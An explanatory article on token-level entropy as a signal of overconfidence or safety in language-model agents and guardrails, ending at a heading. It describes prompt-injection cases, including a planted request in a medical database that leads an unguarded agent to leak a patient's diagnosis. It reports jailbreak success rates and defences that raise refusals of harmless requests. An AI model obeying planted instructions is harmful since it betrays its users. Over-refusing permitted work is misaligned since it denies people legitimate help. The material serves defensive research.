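# Token-level entropy as a sign of overconfidence in language-model agents and guardrails

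## How output entropy is computed, and how it differs from calibration

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. The entropy of that distribution measures how widely the probability is spread. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and rises as more tokens share it. The model already computes these probabilities, so calculating the entropy takes almost no extra computation, and researchers have long used it as a rough measure of uncertainty.

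More recently, researchers have applied entropy to the safety of agents, models that act through software tools. Suppose an agent's next-token predictions grow more concentrated, so that entropy falls, as it approaches a harmful tool call, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) interprets falling entropy as a sign of overconfidence. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) associates it with good tool calls, and *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it before both right and wrong answers. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "overconfidence", which implies a claim about how often a model is right, while the entropy formula doesn't take correctness into account.

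### Agents and guardrail models

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a request, writes some reasoning, proposes a tool call (a web search, a piece of code, a bank transfer), reads the result, and repeats until the task is finished. Each step depends on the request and on all earlier actions and results. Zhou and colleagues call the software around the model the harness. It organizes the calls to the model, runs the tools and manages what stays in memory. A user may ask the agent for something harmful, or an attacker may plant instructions in material the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. The harmful step can be an ordinary tool call, such as a payment to the wrong account number.

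A guardrail model is a separate model that judges whether something is safe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classic jobs as deciding whether a user's prompt is unsafe and deciding whether a model's response is unsafe given that prompt. Guardrails for agents judge a proposed tool call before it runs. Mou and colleagues' guardrail takes the request, the history and the proposed action, and returns a rating of safe, controversial or unsafe. Such a guardrail is usually a language model too, and its verdict is a token, so the verdict's entropy can be computed from its next-token distribution. This measurement is separate from the entropy of the agent's text, and low entropy raises different problems in each because most tokens an agent writes have no right answer to check against, unlike a verdict, at least in a labelled test set.

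### From scores to entropy

The last layer of the network gives each token j a raw score z_j, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. The constant τ is the decoding temperature, which the operator sets. Changing it changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. With three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

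Token-level entropy is Claude Shannon's 1948 measure applied to this distribution:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats. A token with probability p has surprise −log p, which is zero if the token is certain and large if it is improbable. Entropy is the average surprise under the distribution.

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. Most of that comes from the three unlikely tokens, which contribute 0.046 each, while the most likely token contributes 0.03. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69 nats, and one among four gives 1.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely options, which is 1.2, 2 and 4 in these cases. The maximum entropy for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is about 11.5 nats.

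Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, include the temperature in the softmax they use to compute entropy, which can affect comparisons between papers. In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 nats without changing anything the model has learned. Dong and colleagues also point out that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of any particular token. If sampling picks one of the tokens with probability 0.01 in the first case above, the entropy at that step is still 0.17 nats. An agent can therefore take an improbable action at a low-entropy step, though it will seldom do so.

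### Averages, changes and partial records

A response contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, so researchers usually use mean token entropy, which is the sum of the token-level entropies divided by the number of tokens. They may compute it over a whole response, a segment of reasoning or a tool call.

Averaging entropy over many tokens reduces noise, but it can also hide uncertainty about an important choice. In a 20-token tool call, for example, 19 tokens might be boilerplate at 0.01 nats each, while the one that names the recipient is split evenly among four options, at 1.39 nats. The mean is 0.08 nats, which looks like near-certainty. Single-token values avoid this problem but are noisy. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which studied reasoning models that handle both text and images, found that punctuation and function words often dominate single-token entropy, while a "however"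 that changes the direction of the argument may have very low entropy. *ARES* averaged over a sliding window instead. Windows of four to eight tokens located the important points in the reasoning best, and windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal with low-entropy tokens.

Much of the work on agents concerns changes in entropy. Li and colleagues take the mean over the reasoning segment just before tool call k and the mean over the segment just after the tool's reply, and subtract:

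ΔH_k = H(r_k) − H(r_{k−1})

A negative value means that entropy fell. Dong and colleagues instead compare the first tokens after each tool reply with the first tokens of the agent's whole run, which can reverse the sign. If an agent's entropy begins at 0.30 nats, climbs to 0.60 before a tool call and drops to 0.45 after it, ΔH shows a fall but Dong and colleagues' measure shows a rise. Both measures describe entropy after a tool has replied. The safety question is about entropy leading up to a harmful call, before anything has run, so a result about ΔH does not automatically apply to it.

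Many model services return probabilities only for the K most likely tokens, so researchers often rescale those probabilities to add up to one and compute entropy from them. Zhou and colleagues do this, and state explicitly that the result measures concentration among the recorded candidates rather than over the full vocabulary. Suppose two candidates are recorded, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10. Rescaling turns these into 0.80 and 0.20, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats regardless of how the missing half of the probability is distributed. The true entropy is 1.75 nats if that half is split among five more tokens at 0.10 each, and 5.20 nats if it is spread over 5,000 tokens at 0.0001 each.

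The error is small when the recorded tokens cover nearly all the probability and large when the model is most uncertain, because the entropy of K candidates cannot exceed log K. This limit lowers the peaks of the entropy curve, so a real fall from a high starting point may look shallower than it was. The curve's absolute level is also not comparable with that of a curve computed from the full vocabulary.

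### Concentration, correctness, calibration and harm

An agent asked to pay an invoice might open an email in which an attacker has planted a new account number, and copy that number into a bank transfer. Copying is easy for a language model, so each digit might get a probability of 0.97 or more. The entropy would then be low, but it measures only how concentrated the predictions are. Whether they are correct depends on the standard used. The digits match the email perfectly but are wrong for the user's purpose, because they send the money to the wrong account.

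Calibration describes a predictor's record over many predictions, not this one transfer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition, under which a calibrated predictor is right as often as its stated confidence implies, for example in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. A model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the rate at which it is right. Detecting this requires many predictions with known answers, so nobody can detect it from a single run of an agent, however steeply the entropy falls.

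Even with many runs, measuring calibration requires choosing which event the probabilities refer to. The 0.97 on each digit is the probability of the next token, not the probability that the user wants to pay this account. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that calibration error treats a score as a probability of correctness, which a token score need not be. Length also matters because a sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a 20-token tool call with 0.97 at every step has a sequence probability of only 0.54. Models can also state their confidence in words, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model may be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its words, or the reverse.

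A well-calibrated agent can also be harmful. Suppose an agent builds phishing pages for a criminal and gives each page a 90% chance of working. If about 90% of the pages work, the agent's estimates are well calibrated, even though the pages harm people. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) also separate entropy from harm. They interpret a drop in entropy as a point where the model commits to a line of reasoning, not as a sign that the line is unsafe.

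### Measuring calibration

A calibration test needs a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each prediction. For a guardrail, the confidence comes from the verdict token. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computes it by applying the softmax to only the logits of the label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe". If the logit for "safe" is 4 higher than the logit for "unsafe", the guardrail's confidence is about 98% and the entropy of its verdict is about 0.09 nats. With only two labels, either number determines the other, so low entropy means high confidence. The calibration test then checks whether verdicts given with about 98% confidence are correct about 98% of the time.

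The most common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins B_m of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a guardrail gives 100 verdicts at 98% confidence and 80 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 18 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.18. Now add 100 verdicts at 70% confidence, of which 68 are right. The gap in that bin is only 2 points, so the overall ECE falls to 0.10, although the confident verdicts are as unreliable as before. ECE also uses the absolute size of each gap, so underconfidence raises it as much as overconfidence does. A high ECE is evidence of overconfidence only if the gaps come from confidence exceeding accuracy.

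A model can also reach a low ECE without being informative. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that a predictor which always reports its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, yet gives no hint as to which predictions are wrong. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, where y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

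Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

The 100 verdicts at 98% confidence score 0.19. If the guardrail had reported 80% every time, it would have scored a better 0.16, the lowest score possible here with constant confidence. It could score lower only by giving its wrong verdicts less confidence than its right ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only that last ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The guardrail that reports 98% on everything scores 0.5, because ties count as half.

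Suppose instead that it reports 99% on each of the 80 right verdicts and 95% on each of the 20 wrong ones. Every wrong verdict now has lower confidence than every right one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But the average confidence is still 98.2%, while accuracy is 80%. With one bin for everything above 90%, the ECE is 0.18. With finer bins that separate the 95s from the 99s, it is 0.20. This dependence on where the analyst draws the bins is another weakness of ECE.

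Something similar happens in real guardrails, although developers usually test how well a guardrail ranks unsafe text above safe text, not how well it ranks its errors. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking score, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.06 out of 100. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, scored 92.66 but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.0875 compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard.

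Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) explains that rescaling a score by a temperature leaves the ranking unchanged, because a higher score always maps to a higher score. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that fitting a correction on half of the labelled data brought nearly every confidence method it tested to a low ECE, but could not improve any method's ranking. Poor calibration can therefore often be corrected if someone has labelled examples resembling the cases the system will meet, but rescaling will not help a score that fails to separate errors from correct answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC partly because the confidence signals it studies may rank answers properly while being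 on the wrong scale. The scale still matters for a deployed system, since a rule such as "ask a person whenever confidence is below 90%" would never fire for the guardrail in the last example.

This reassurance about ranking applies to a single score but not to entropies over a whole vocabulary, where changing the temperature can reorder the steps of a run. For example, an even two-way split has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a distribution with 0.90 on one token and 0.001 on each of a hundred others has 0.79. Halving the temperature leaves the first at 0.69 but reduces the second almost to zero.

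Published calibration figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results. Calibration is also harder to measure for agents because, as Lin and colleagues point out, correctness labels for the intermediate steps of a task often do not exist. Without those labels, a researcher can plot an agent's entropy at every token but cannot compare it with whether each step was correct.

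### Missing knowledge and many wordings

Token-level entropy can reflect uncertainty about a fact or only about wording. If a model assigns equal probability to 1912 and 1913 as the date of a treaty, the entropy at the final digit is 0.69 nats. The entropy is also 0.69 nats when a model asked for the capital of France is equally likely to begin with "Paris" or "It's", even if it would answer Paris either way.

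Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and in principle more data can reduce it. Uncertainty that comes from the task itself, such as a vague request with several valid readings, is aleatoric, and more data about the world will not remove it. Freedom of wording resembles the second kind, in that a perfectly informed model would still spread its probability over several phrasings. In theory one can separate the two by imagining many models, all consistent with the training data, and averaging their predictions. Lin and colleagues set out the standard identity:

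entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement among the models

An ensemble's total entropy is 0.69 nats both when every model splits evenly between two tokens and when half the models are certain of one token and half are certain of the other. In the first case the models agree, so all of the entropy is aleatoric. In the second, all of it comes from disagreement between models, which is the epistemic part. A deployed system is usually one model with one set of weights, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts all of its entropy as aleatoric, even when the model is uncertain because it lacks a fact.

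An agent that lacks a fact should look it up, one with an ambiguous request should ask its user, and one that merely has several ways to phrase a sentence should carry on. Token-level entropy does not distinguish these cases, which is one reason some researchers measure entropy over an agent's possible actions (action entropy) or over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning (semantic entropy).

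## The view that falling entropy warns of overconfident harmful action

An agent that has begun a harmful task tends to carry on with it. Each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so once it has stated a plan, it is more likely to follow that plan and less likely to do anything else. If that is right, entropy should fall as the agent approaches a harmful call, and a monitor that tracks entropy could intervene before the tool runs. The monitor wouldn't have to be designed for a particular kind of attack, because it would only measure whether other courses of action were still likely.

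### Falling entropy in an agent under attack

The most direct evidence comes from Mou and colleagues, who plotted the token-by-token entropy of an agent's output. The agent used the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and followed the ReAct format, writing a thought before each tool call. Without a guardrail, entropy fell steadily as the agent reasoned and called tools. Mou and colleagues interpret this fall as overconfident execution of potentially harmful actions. When a guardrail flagged a call and its feedback entered the agent's context, entropy rose. They conclude that the feedback keeps the agent uncertain in risky situations and so encourages it to explore safer options.

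The word "overconfident" is partly justified here. One of the benchmarks, Agent Security Bench, includes attacks in which a harmless tool returns a planted instruction. Without a guardrail, the agent carried out the planted task in 86.5% of cases. If a correct action is one that serves the user, an agent that gives high probability to every token of its tool calls in these attacks is confident and usually wrong.

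But when most runs end in harm, almost anything that happens in them will precede harm. Falling entropy is a useful warning only if it is rarer, or less steep, in runs where the agent does what its user wants. Mou and colleagues do not make that comparison, match the entropy of individual steps to labels of harm, or state how many runs the curves represent. They could have labelled steps using the rules from their benchmark, TS-Bench, whose evaluation set classes 3,774 of 7,188 proposed tool calls as safe. Those calls came from other models, so the comparison would have needed new runs.

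Entropy is also likely to fall for ordinary reasons. A ReAct step moves from free prose to a tool name from a fixed list, then to arguments in a rigid syntax, so entropy tends to drop within each step whether or not the call is harmful. Longer runs also contain more names, file paths and phrases for the agent to repeat, which can lower entropy further.

Harmless tasks can show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues ran Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. With a harness called OpenClaw, mean token entropy was highest in runs with a single tool call and lower in runs with more, and the curves for right and wrong answers stayed close together. Because this compares different runs instead of following one run over time, it is only indirect evidence about the fall that Mou and colleagues plotted. With another harness, OpenCode,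 entropy in runs with wrong answers was highest at around four calls. Li and colleagues found that in ordinary tasks, falling entropy also accompanies good tool calls.

### What the guardrail's feedback does

The experimental part of ToolSafe is stronger than the entropy plot. The system, TS-Flow, puts a guardrail model called TS-Guard between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent writes a thought and proposes a tool call, which the software holds back.
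2. TS-Guard writes a short analysis, answers yes or no to whether the request is malicious and whether an attacker has diverted the agent, and then gives its safety rating.
3. If the call looks safe, the tool runs and the agent receives the result. Otherwise the agent receives TS-Guard's output in place of a result, with a suggestion to try safer tool calls.
4. The agent writes its next thought with that text in its context, and the loop continues.

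In one of their examples, a user asks a medical agent to review a treatment plan. The medical database returns a planted request to send another patient's cancer diagnosis to a research team. Without the guardrail, the agent shares the diagnosis through a tool named DiagnosisDataLeak. With it, the agent proposes the same call and receives an explanation that it has strayed from the user's task, that an attack may be responsible, and that the call risks exposing private data. The agent repeats these points in its next thought and opens a prescription tool instead. That tool returns the same planted request, but the agent doesn't act on it.

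Mou and colleagues report that TS-Flow reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and increased benign task completion by about 10% under prompt injection. The table gives their results for the Qwen agent as percentages. AgentDojo is a second prompt-injection benchmark, and AgentHarm consists of harmful user requests. The middle column shows results for LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard as its checker. LlamaFirewall is a guardrail system from Meta that ends the run when it detects a problem.

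| Measure | No guardrail | Run ended | Feedback (TS-Flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, instruction planted in tool output | 86.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| User's task completed, same attack | 52.3 | 50.0 | 58.1 |
| Attack success, instruction added to the user's prompt | 95.3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| User's task completed, same attack | 18.8 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 17.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Harmful requests refused, AgentHarm | 42.0 | 97.2 | 95.5 |

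These are large effects, and an agent built on GPT-4o showed a similar drop for instructions planted in tool output, from 80.0% to 6.2%. But ending the run was slightly safer than giving feedback. LlamaFirewall also screens inputs with a second model, so the two systems differ in more than how they respond after detection. Still, the agent writes no more tokens once a run has ended, so a rise in its entropy cannot explain why the attack failed, and detecting the harmful call and not running it is enough to stop the attack.

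Feedback raised the share of users' tasks that the agent finished from 50% to 58% in one setting, and from 4% to 30% in the other. After a blocked call, an agent needs another course of action to finish the task, and a wider spread of probability might help it find one.

In an ablation (an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes), Mou and colleagues gave the agent only TS-Guard's safety rating, without the analysis or the yes-or-no answers. Attacks using planted instructions then succeeded 26.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% with full feedback and 86.5% with none. The rating alone therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total reduction. However, the agent completed the user's task only 52.5% of the time, about the same as with no guardrail. On AgentHarm, it refused 95.5% of harmful requests with full feedback and 79.5% with the rating alone.

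The information in the longer feedback seems to explain much of its benefit. An agent that learns why its call was dangerous and what the user's task was has a better chance of returning to that task. But the longer feedback may also have raised entropy more, which would fit the entropy explanation. Mou and colleagues do not report the agent's entropy under the two kinds of feedback, so the ablation can't rule this out. A better test would insert text of the same length that raises entropy as much but contains nothing about the danger.

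Other work suggests that entropy also rises after feedback unrelated to safety. Dong and colleagues studied a search agent and a Python agent on ordinary tasks, and found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool reply. It rose more after search results than after Python output, which they attribute to search results being informative prose while Python mostly returns numbers. TS-Guard's output averages about 200 tokens of mostly prose, so it should have a similar effect. *ProCredit* (2026), which studies the training of tool-using agents, compares kinds of feedback within the same run. Entropy rose relative to ordinary turns after tool errors, which for the agent are much like blocked calls, and in a model with 35 billion parameters it rose early and then fell.

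The sampling settings pose a further problem for the proposed mechanism. Mou and colleagues ran the open models in their evaluation at a temperature of 0.1 with top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the feedback leaves the agent split 60 to 40 between two tokens, the entropy is 0.67 nats. A temperature of 0.1 raises the ratio between their probabilities to its tenth power, from 1.5 to about 58. The first token then has over 98% of the probability, so top-p sampling discards the second.

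With these settings an agent almost always writes its most likely token, however high the entropy was before the temperature was applied. To change the agent's behaviour, the feedback has to change which token is most likely. It can do this by explaining that a call would leak a patient's records, for example, but a flatter distribution alone is not enough unless two tokens are nearly tied.

### Decision-locking in reasoning models

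Kim and colleagues use low entropy in a more limited way. They study reasoning models, which think at length in writing before they answer. These models call no tools in the experiments, so the harm is a dangerous answer to a user's request. Kim and colleagues interpret a drop in entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a decision, which they call "decision-locking". They argue that the model is then unlikely to revise its reasoning without a prompt, so low entropy marks a good moment to ask about safety, whatever the answer turns out to be.

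The idea came from a preliminary experiment in which Kim and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from JailBreakBench, a standard safety benchmark, to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and kept 87 valid responses. LlamaGuard3, a guardrail model from Meta, classed 49 of the answers as safe and 38 as unsafe. GPT-4.1 then labelled each paragraph of the thinking as self-questioning about whether the request was harmful, safe (such as a refusal), harmful, or neutral. Self-questioning made up about 15% of the paragraphs in responses with safe answers and 4% in those with unsafe answers. Self-questioning paragraphs were also the most likely to be followed immediately by a safe paragraph.

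They then compared the average entropy just before each kind of paragraph:

| Next paragraph | Average entropy before it | Number of paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-questioning | 1.296 | 92 |
| Harmful | 1.451 | 598 |
| Safe | 1.482 | 128 |
| Neutral | 1.549 | 161 |

In this experiment, average entropy before harmful and safe paragraphs differed by only 0.03, so a monitor could hardly use it to tell which was coming. The clearest difference was that average entropy was lowest just before the model began to question the request, the behaviour most closely associated with safe answers.

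Kim and colleagues argue that self-correction arises from commitment rather than hesitation, and that a reminder at such moments imitates what the model does when it corrects itself. That may be right, but the low entropy may have a simpler explanation, since self-questioning often begins with a stock word such as "Wait", which is easy to predict. The statistical evidence is also modest. The difference between self-questioning and the other paragraphs has a p-value of 0.032, but the test treats all 979 paragraphs as independent, although they come from only 87 responses. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues describe the same low-entropy triggers as signs of a conflict between harmful intent and safety constraints, which is hard to reconcile with commitment.

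Their defence, SafeRemind, needs no training. While the model is thinking, the software computes the entropy of the next token at each newline. If the entropy is below 0.5 and no reminder has appeared yet, the software inserts one and lets the model continue. The reminder begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" and lists categories of forbidden content. It tells the model not to respond if the request falls into one of them, and adds that a disclaimer may not be enough. The rule checks whether entropy is low at a newline, not whether it has fallen.

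*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) re-implements the method for its own comparison, and this version does respond to a fall in entropy. It inserts a reminder when a token's entropy is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average over a ten-token window, up to three times per request. It can therefore intervene at quite different points from the original, although the two share a name and rationale.

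SafeRemind made the models safer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that LlamaGuard3 classed as safe rose from 53.0% to 90.0% on JailBreakBench and from 45.0% to 90.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. On JailBreakBench, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 71% to 98%, and QwQ 32B went from 93% to 99%. The method also worked against DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes, where safe answers rose from 62% to 97%. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 88.4% to 86.2%. The larger drawback was that refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.4% to 19.2%.

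### Whether low entropy is the right moment

These gains show that a safety reminder works. To show that low entropy is the right time for it, one needs to vary the timing and keep the reminder the same. Kim and colleagues did some of this with the 7-billion-parameter model, allowing at most one insertion per response:

| When the reminder appears | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
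|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| Entropy below 0.5 | 90.0 | 19.2 |
| Entropy below 1.0 | 94.0 | 27.2 |
| Entropy below 2.0 | 96.0 | 28.0 |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 90.0 | 24.4 |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 86.0 | 18.4 |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 73.0 | 8.8 |
| Entropy above 2.0 | 57.0 | 4.4 |
| Always, in the thinking | 100.0 | 31.6 |

SafeRemind inserts its reminder when entropy is below 0.5, but inserting it when entropy is above 0.5 produced exactly as many safe answers. The low-entropy version did refuse fewer harmless requests, 19.2% against 24.4%. A version that inserts the reminder when entropy is above 1.0 refused fewer still, at 18.4%, and gave 86% safe answers. Its safety result differs from SafeRemind's by four requests out of 100, which could easily be chance.

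Kim and colleagues emphasise that inserting the reminder when entropy is below a threshold gave consistently higher safety scores, which is true of the higher thresholds. This could also be explained by how easily each rule is satisfied. Any newline with entropy below 0.5 also has entropy below 2.0, so the looser rule always fires at least as early. Likewise, "above 0.5" is looser than "above 2.0". In both directions, looser rules gave more safe answers and more refusals of harmless requests. The loosest rule, always inserting the reminder, scored 100% on safety and had the most refusals. It also reduced accuracy in mathematics to 79.6%, so there is a benefit in not reminding the model every time. Kim and colleagues don't test reminders at randomly chosen newlines, inserted as often as SafeRemind inserts them, so their results don't show whether choosing by entropy is better than choosing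 at random.

The wording of the reminder mattered more than the choice between low and high entropy at 0.5. When the model wrote its own reminder for each request, safe answers on JailBreakBench reached 68%, compared with 90% for the fixed text. The self-written reminders were often ambiguous, apparently because the harmful request influenced them. The content of the inserted text also made a large difference in ToolSafe. Kim and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the reminders must have worked by changing which tokens were most likely.

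### Early commitment in bandit experiments

The idea that language-model agents commit too early is older than either of these systems, and the better evidence for it comes from a setting unrelated to harm. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had agents play a two-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average rewards. The options were two buttons, and the agent had to earn as many points as it could. Each press gave a random number of points with a standard deviation of 10, and the two buttons' averages were 95 and 105, 99 and 101, or 100 and 100.

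To separate averages of 95 and 105 by two standard errors, a player needs about eight presses of each button, and for 99 and 101, about 200. The agents, built on the open model Mixtral-8x7B, usually settled on one button after a handful of presses in all three versions, and with averages of 99 and 101 they often settled on the worse one. When the averages were equal, settling early did no harm, but the agents still behaved as if one button were better. Another open model, DBRX, did the same with equal averages.

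Rahn and colleagues measured action entropy, not token-level entropy. At each round they sampled 25 responses and computed the entropy of the choices. This entropy fell rapidly in every version of the game. To counter this, they raised the sampling temperature until the responses no longer contained a readable choice, but the agents still committed to one button.

In one example run, Rahn and colleagues sampled 20 complete continuations after each token of the agent's thought and counted how many ended with the first button. At the fourth step, the likely choice shifted as the thought unfolded, but by the seventeenth it no longer depended on the thought. This suggests that more randomness in the tokens then gives the agent more ways to justify the same button. That counts against the claim that higher token-level entropy leads an agent to explore, although raising the temperature is not the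 same as giving the agent new information.

Their own remedy, Entropic Activation Steering, changes the network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It computes a direction associated with high action entropy:

u = (1/Z) Σ_k Σ_t h_{k,t} (z_{k,t} − z̄_k)

Here z_{k,t} is the activation at the end of the prompt at step t of run k, z̄_k is the average activation over that run, h_{k,t} is the action entropy at that step, and Z is the sum of all the entropies. Subtracting the run's average removes what is specific to its history, and the weights are larger at steps where the choice was still open. While the agent writes its response, the method adds a multiple of u to the activations at one layer.

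This raised action entropy far more than temperature did, and the agents kept switching between buttons for longer. In their thoughts, words such as "superior" and "reinforces" gave way to "variance" and "uncertainty". A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the direction matters. The original vector also worked when the task used slot machines instead of buttons. Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal representation of uncertainty about its actions. However, their main results concern how much the agents explore, and more exploration doesn't guarantee a higher score.

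Later work has found similar behaviour in newer models. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in games of 100 rounds, with 200 games per condition. The models answered with a single token, so temperature acted directly on the choice. When both options paid out 25% of the time and the temperature was zero, the models chose the same option in 80% or more of the rounds in at least 90% of the games. Even at a temperature of 2, DeepSeek repeated a losing choice about 85% of the time.

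Such rigidity doesn't always hurt performance. When one option won 75% of the time and the other 25%, the three models won between 72 and 75 rounds in their better settings, close to the 75 expected from always picking the better option. Raising the temperature to 2 made Gemini-2.5 switch after about half its losses, and it won only 50 rounds, as expected from random choice. Wang and colleagues explain the general pattern with a learning model in which the agents update slowly and choose almost deterministically, so they keep choosing whichever option happened to win early.

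The same thing happens when the options are other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers should handle a task in each of 50 rounds. In most runs, the agents settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many they settled on the worse one and never reconsidered.

Models that reason about exploration don't necessarily explore, either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that 92% of reasoning models' traces contained references to exploration, but the strength of the stated intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare the models' choices were. The correlations became positive when the models could call a tool that estimated uncertainty.

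Work on agents with search tools suggests that early commitment may not be a fault. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that require looking things up. They measured how similar the model's internal states were across runs at the fourth step. Greater similarity went with less variation in the length of the runs (a correlation of −0.35), but much of this was because the runs had retrieved the same documents. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference consistent with chance.

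Mehta and Datta also explicitly told the agent to commit to a strategy at the third step. Its runs varied 28% less than with neutral filler text of the same length. Its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with no added text.

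## The view that low entropy marks safe or competent behaviour

A developer may also want a model to commit early. Safety training reinforces refusals of harmful requests until a few ways of refusing take up most of the probability. An agent that has found the right document should also have lower entropy over its next step than one that is still searching. On this view, low entropy marks well-trained or well-informed behaviour, and entropy rises when something goes wrong, such as when an attacker pushes the model into text it seldom produced in training. Harm should then come with high entropy, the opposite of what Mou and colleagues inferred from their agent's falling entropy.

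### Refusals and harmful answers

The main evidence on safety comes from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*. They tested four small open models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and compared the mean token entropy of the refusals with that of the harmful answers. Cohen's d, in the last column, is the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation.

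| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Difference | Cohen's d (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 1.015 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.938 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.828 |

The difference has the same sign in all four models and is far too large to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap considerably. Shen and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0.303 to 0.569. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the best entropy threshold would flag harmful answers at a rate only 57 percentage points higher than the rate at which it wrongly flagged refusals. For Llama-3.2-3B, the margin is 30 points. Each model would also need its own threshold, since refusals from Qwen2.5-3B had nearly as much entropy as harmful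 answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

Shen and colleagues explain the difference by rehearsal. They model a safety-trained model's response o to a harmful request q as a mixture of refusal templates r, each with a weight α_r:

P(o | q) ≈ Σ_r α_r P(o | r)

Once the model begins a template, nearly every word that follows is fixed, so entropy is low. A jailbreak pushes the model away from its templates towards answers for which it has none, and the conflict between the two spreads probability over more tokens. The results for individual words fit this account. Entropy was lowest at words of refusal such as "cannot" and "illegal", higher at ordinary function words, and highest at words of compliance such as "sure" and "steps".

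The formal part of the argument proves only that the mixture has much lower entropy than a uniform distribution. The same is true of almost any fluent text, including instructions for a crime.

### Low entropy as a training reward

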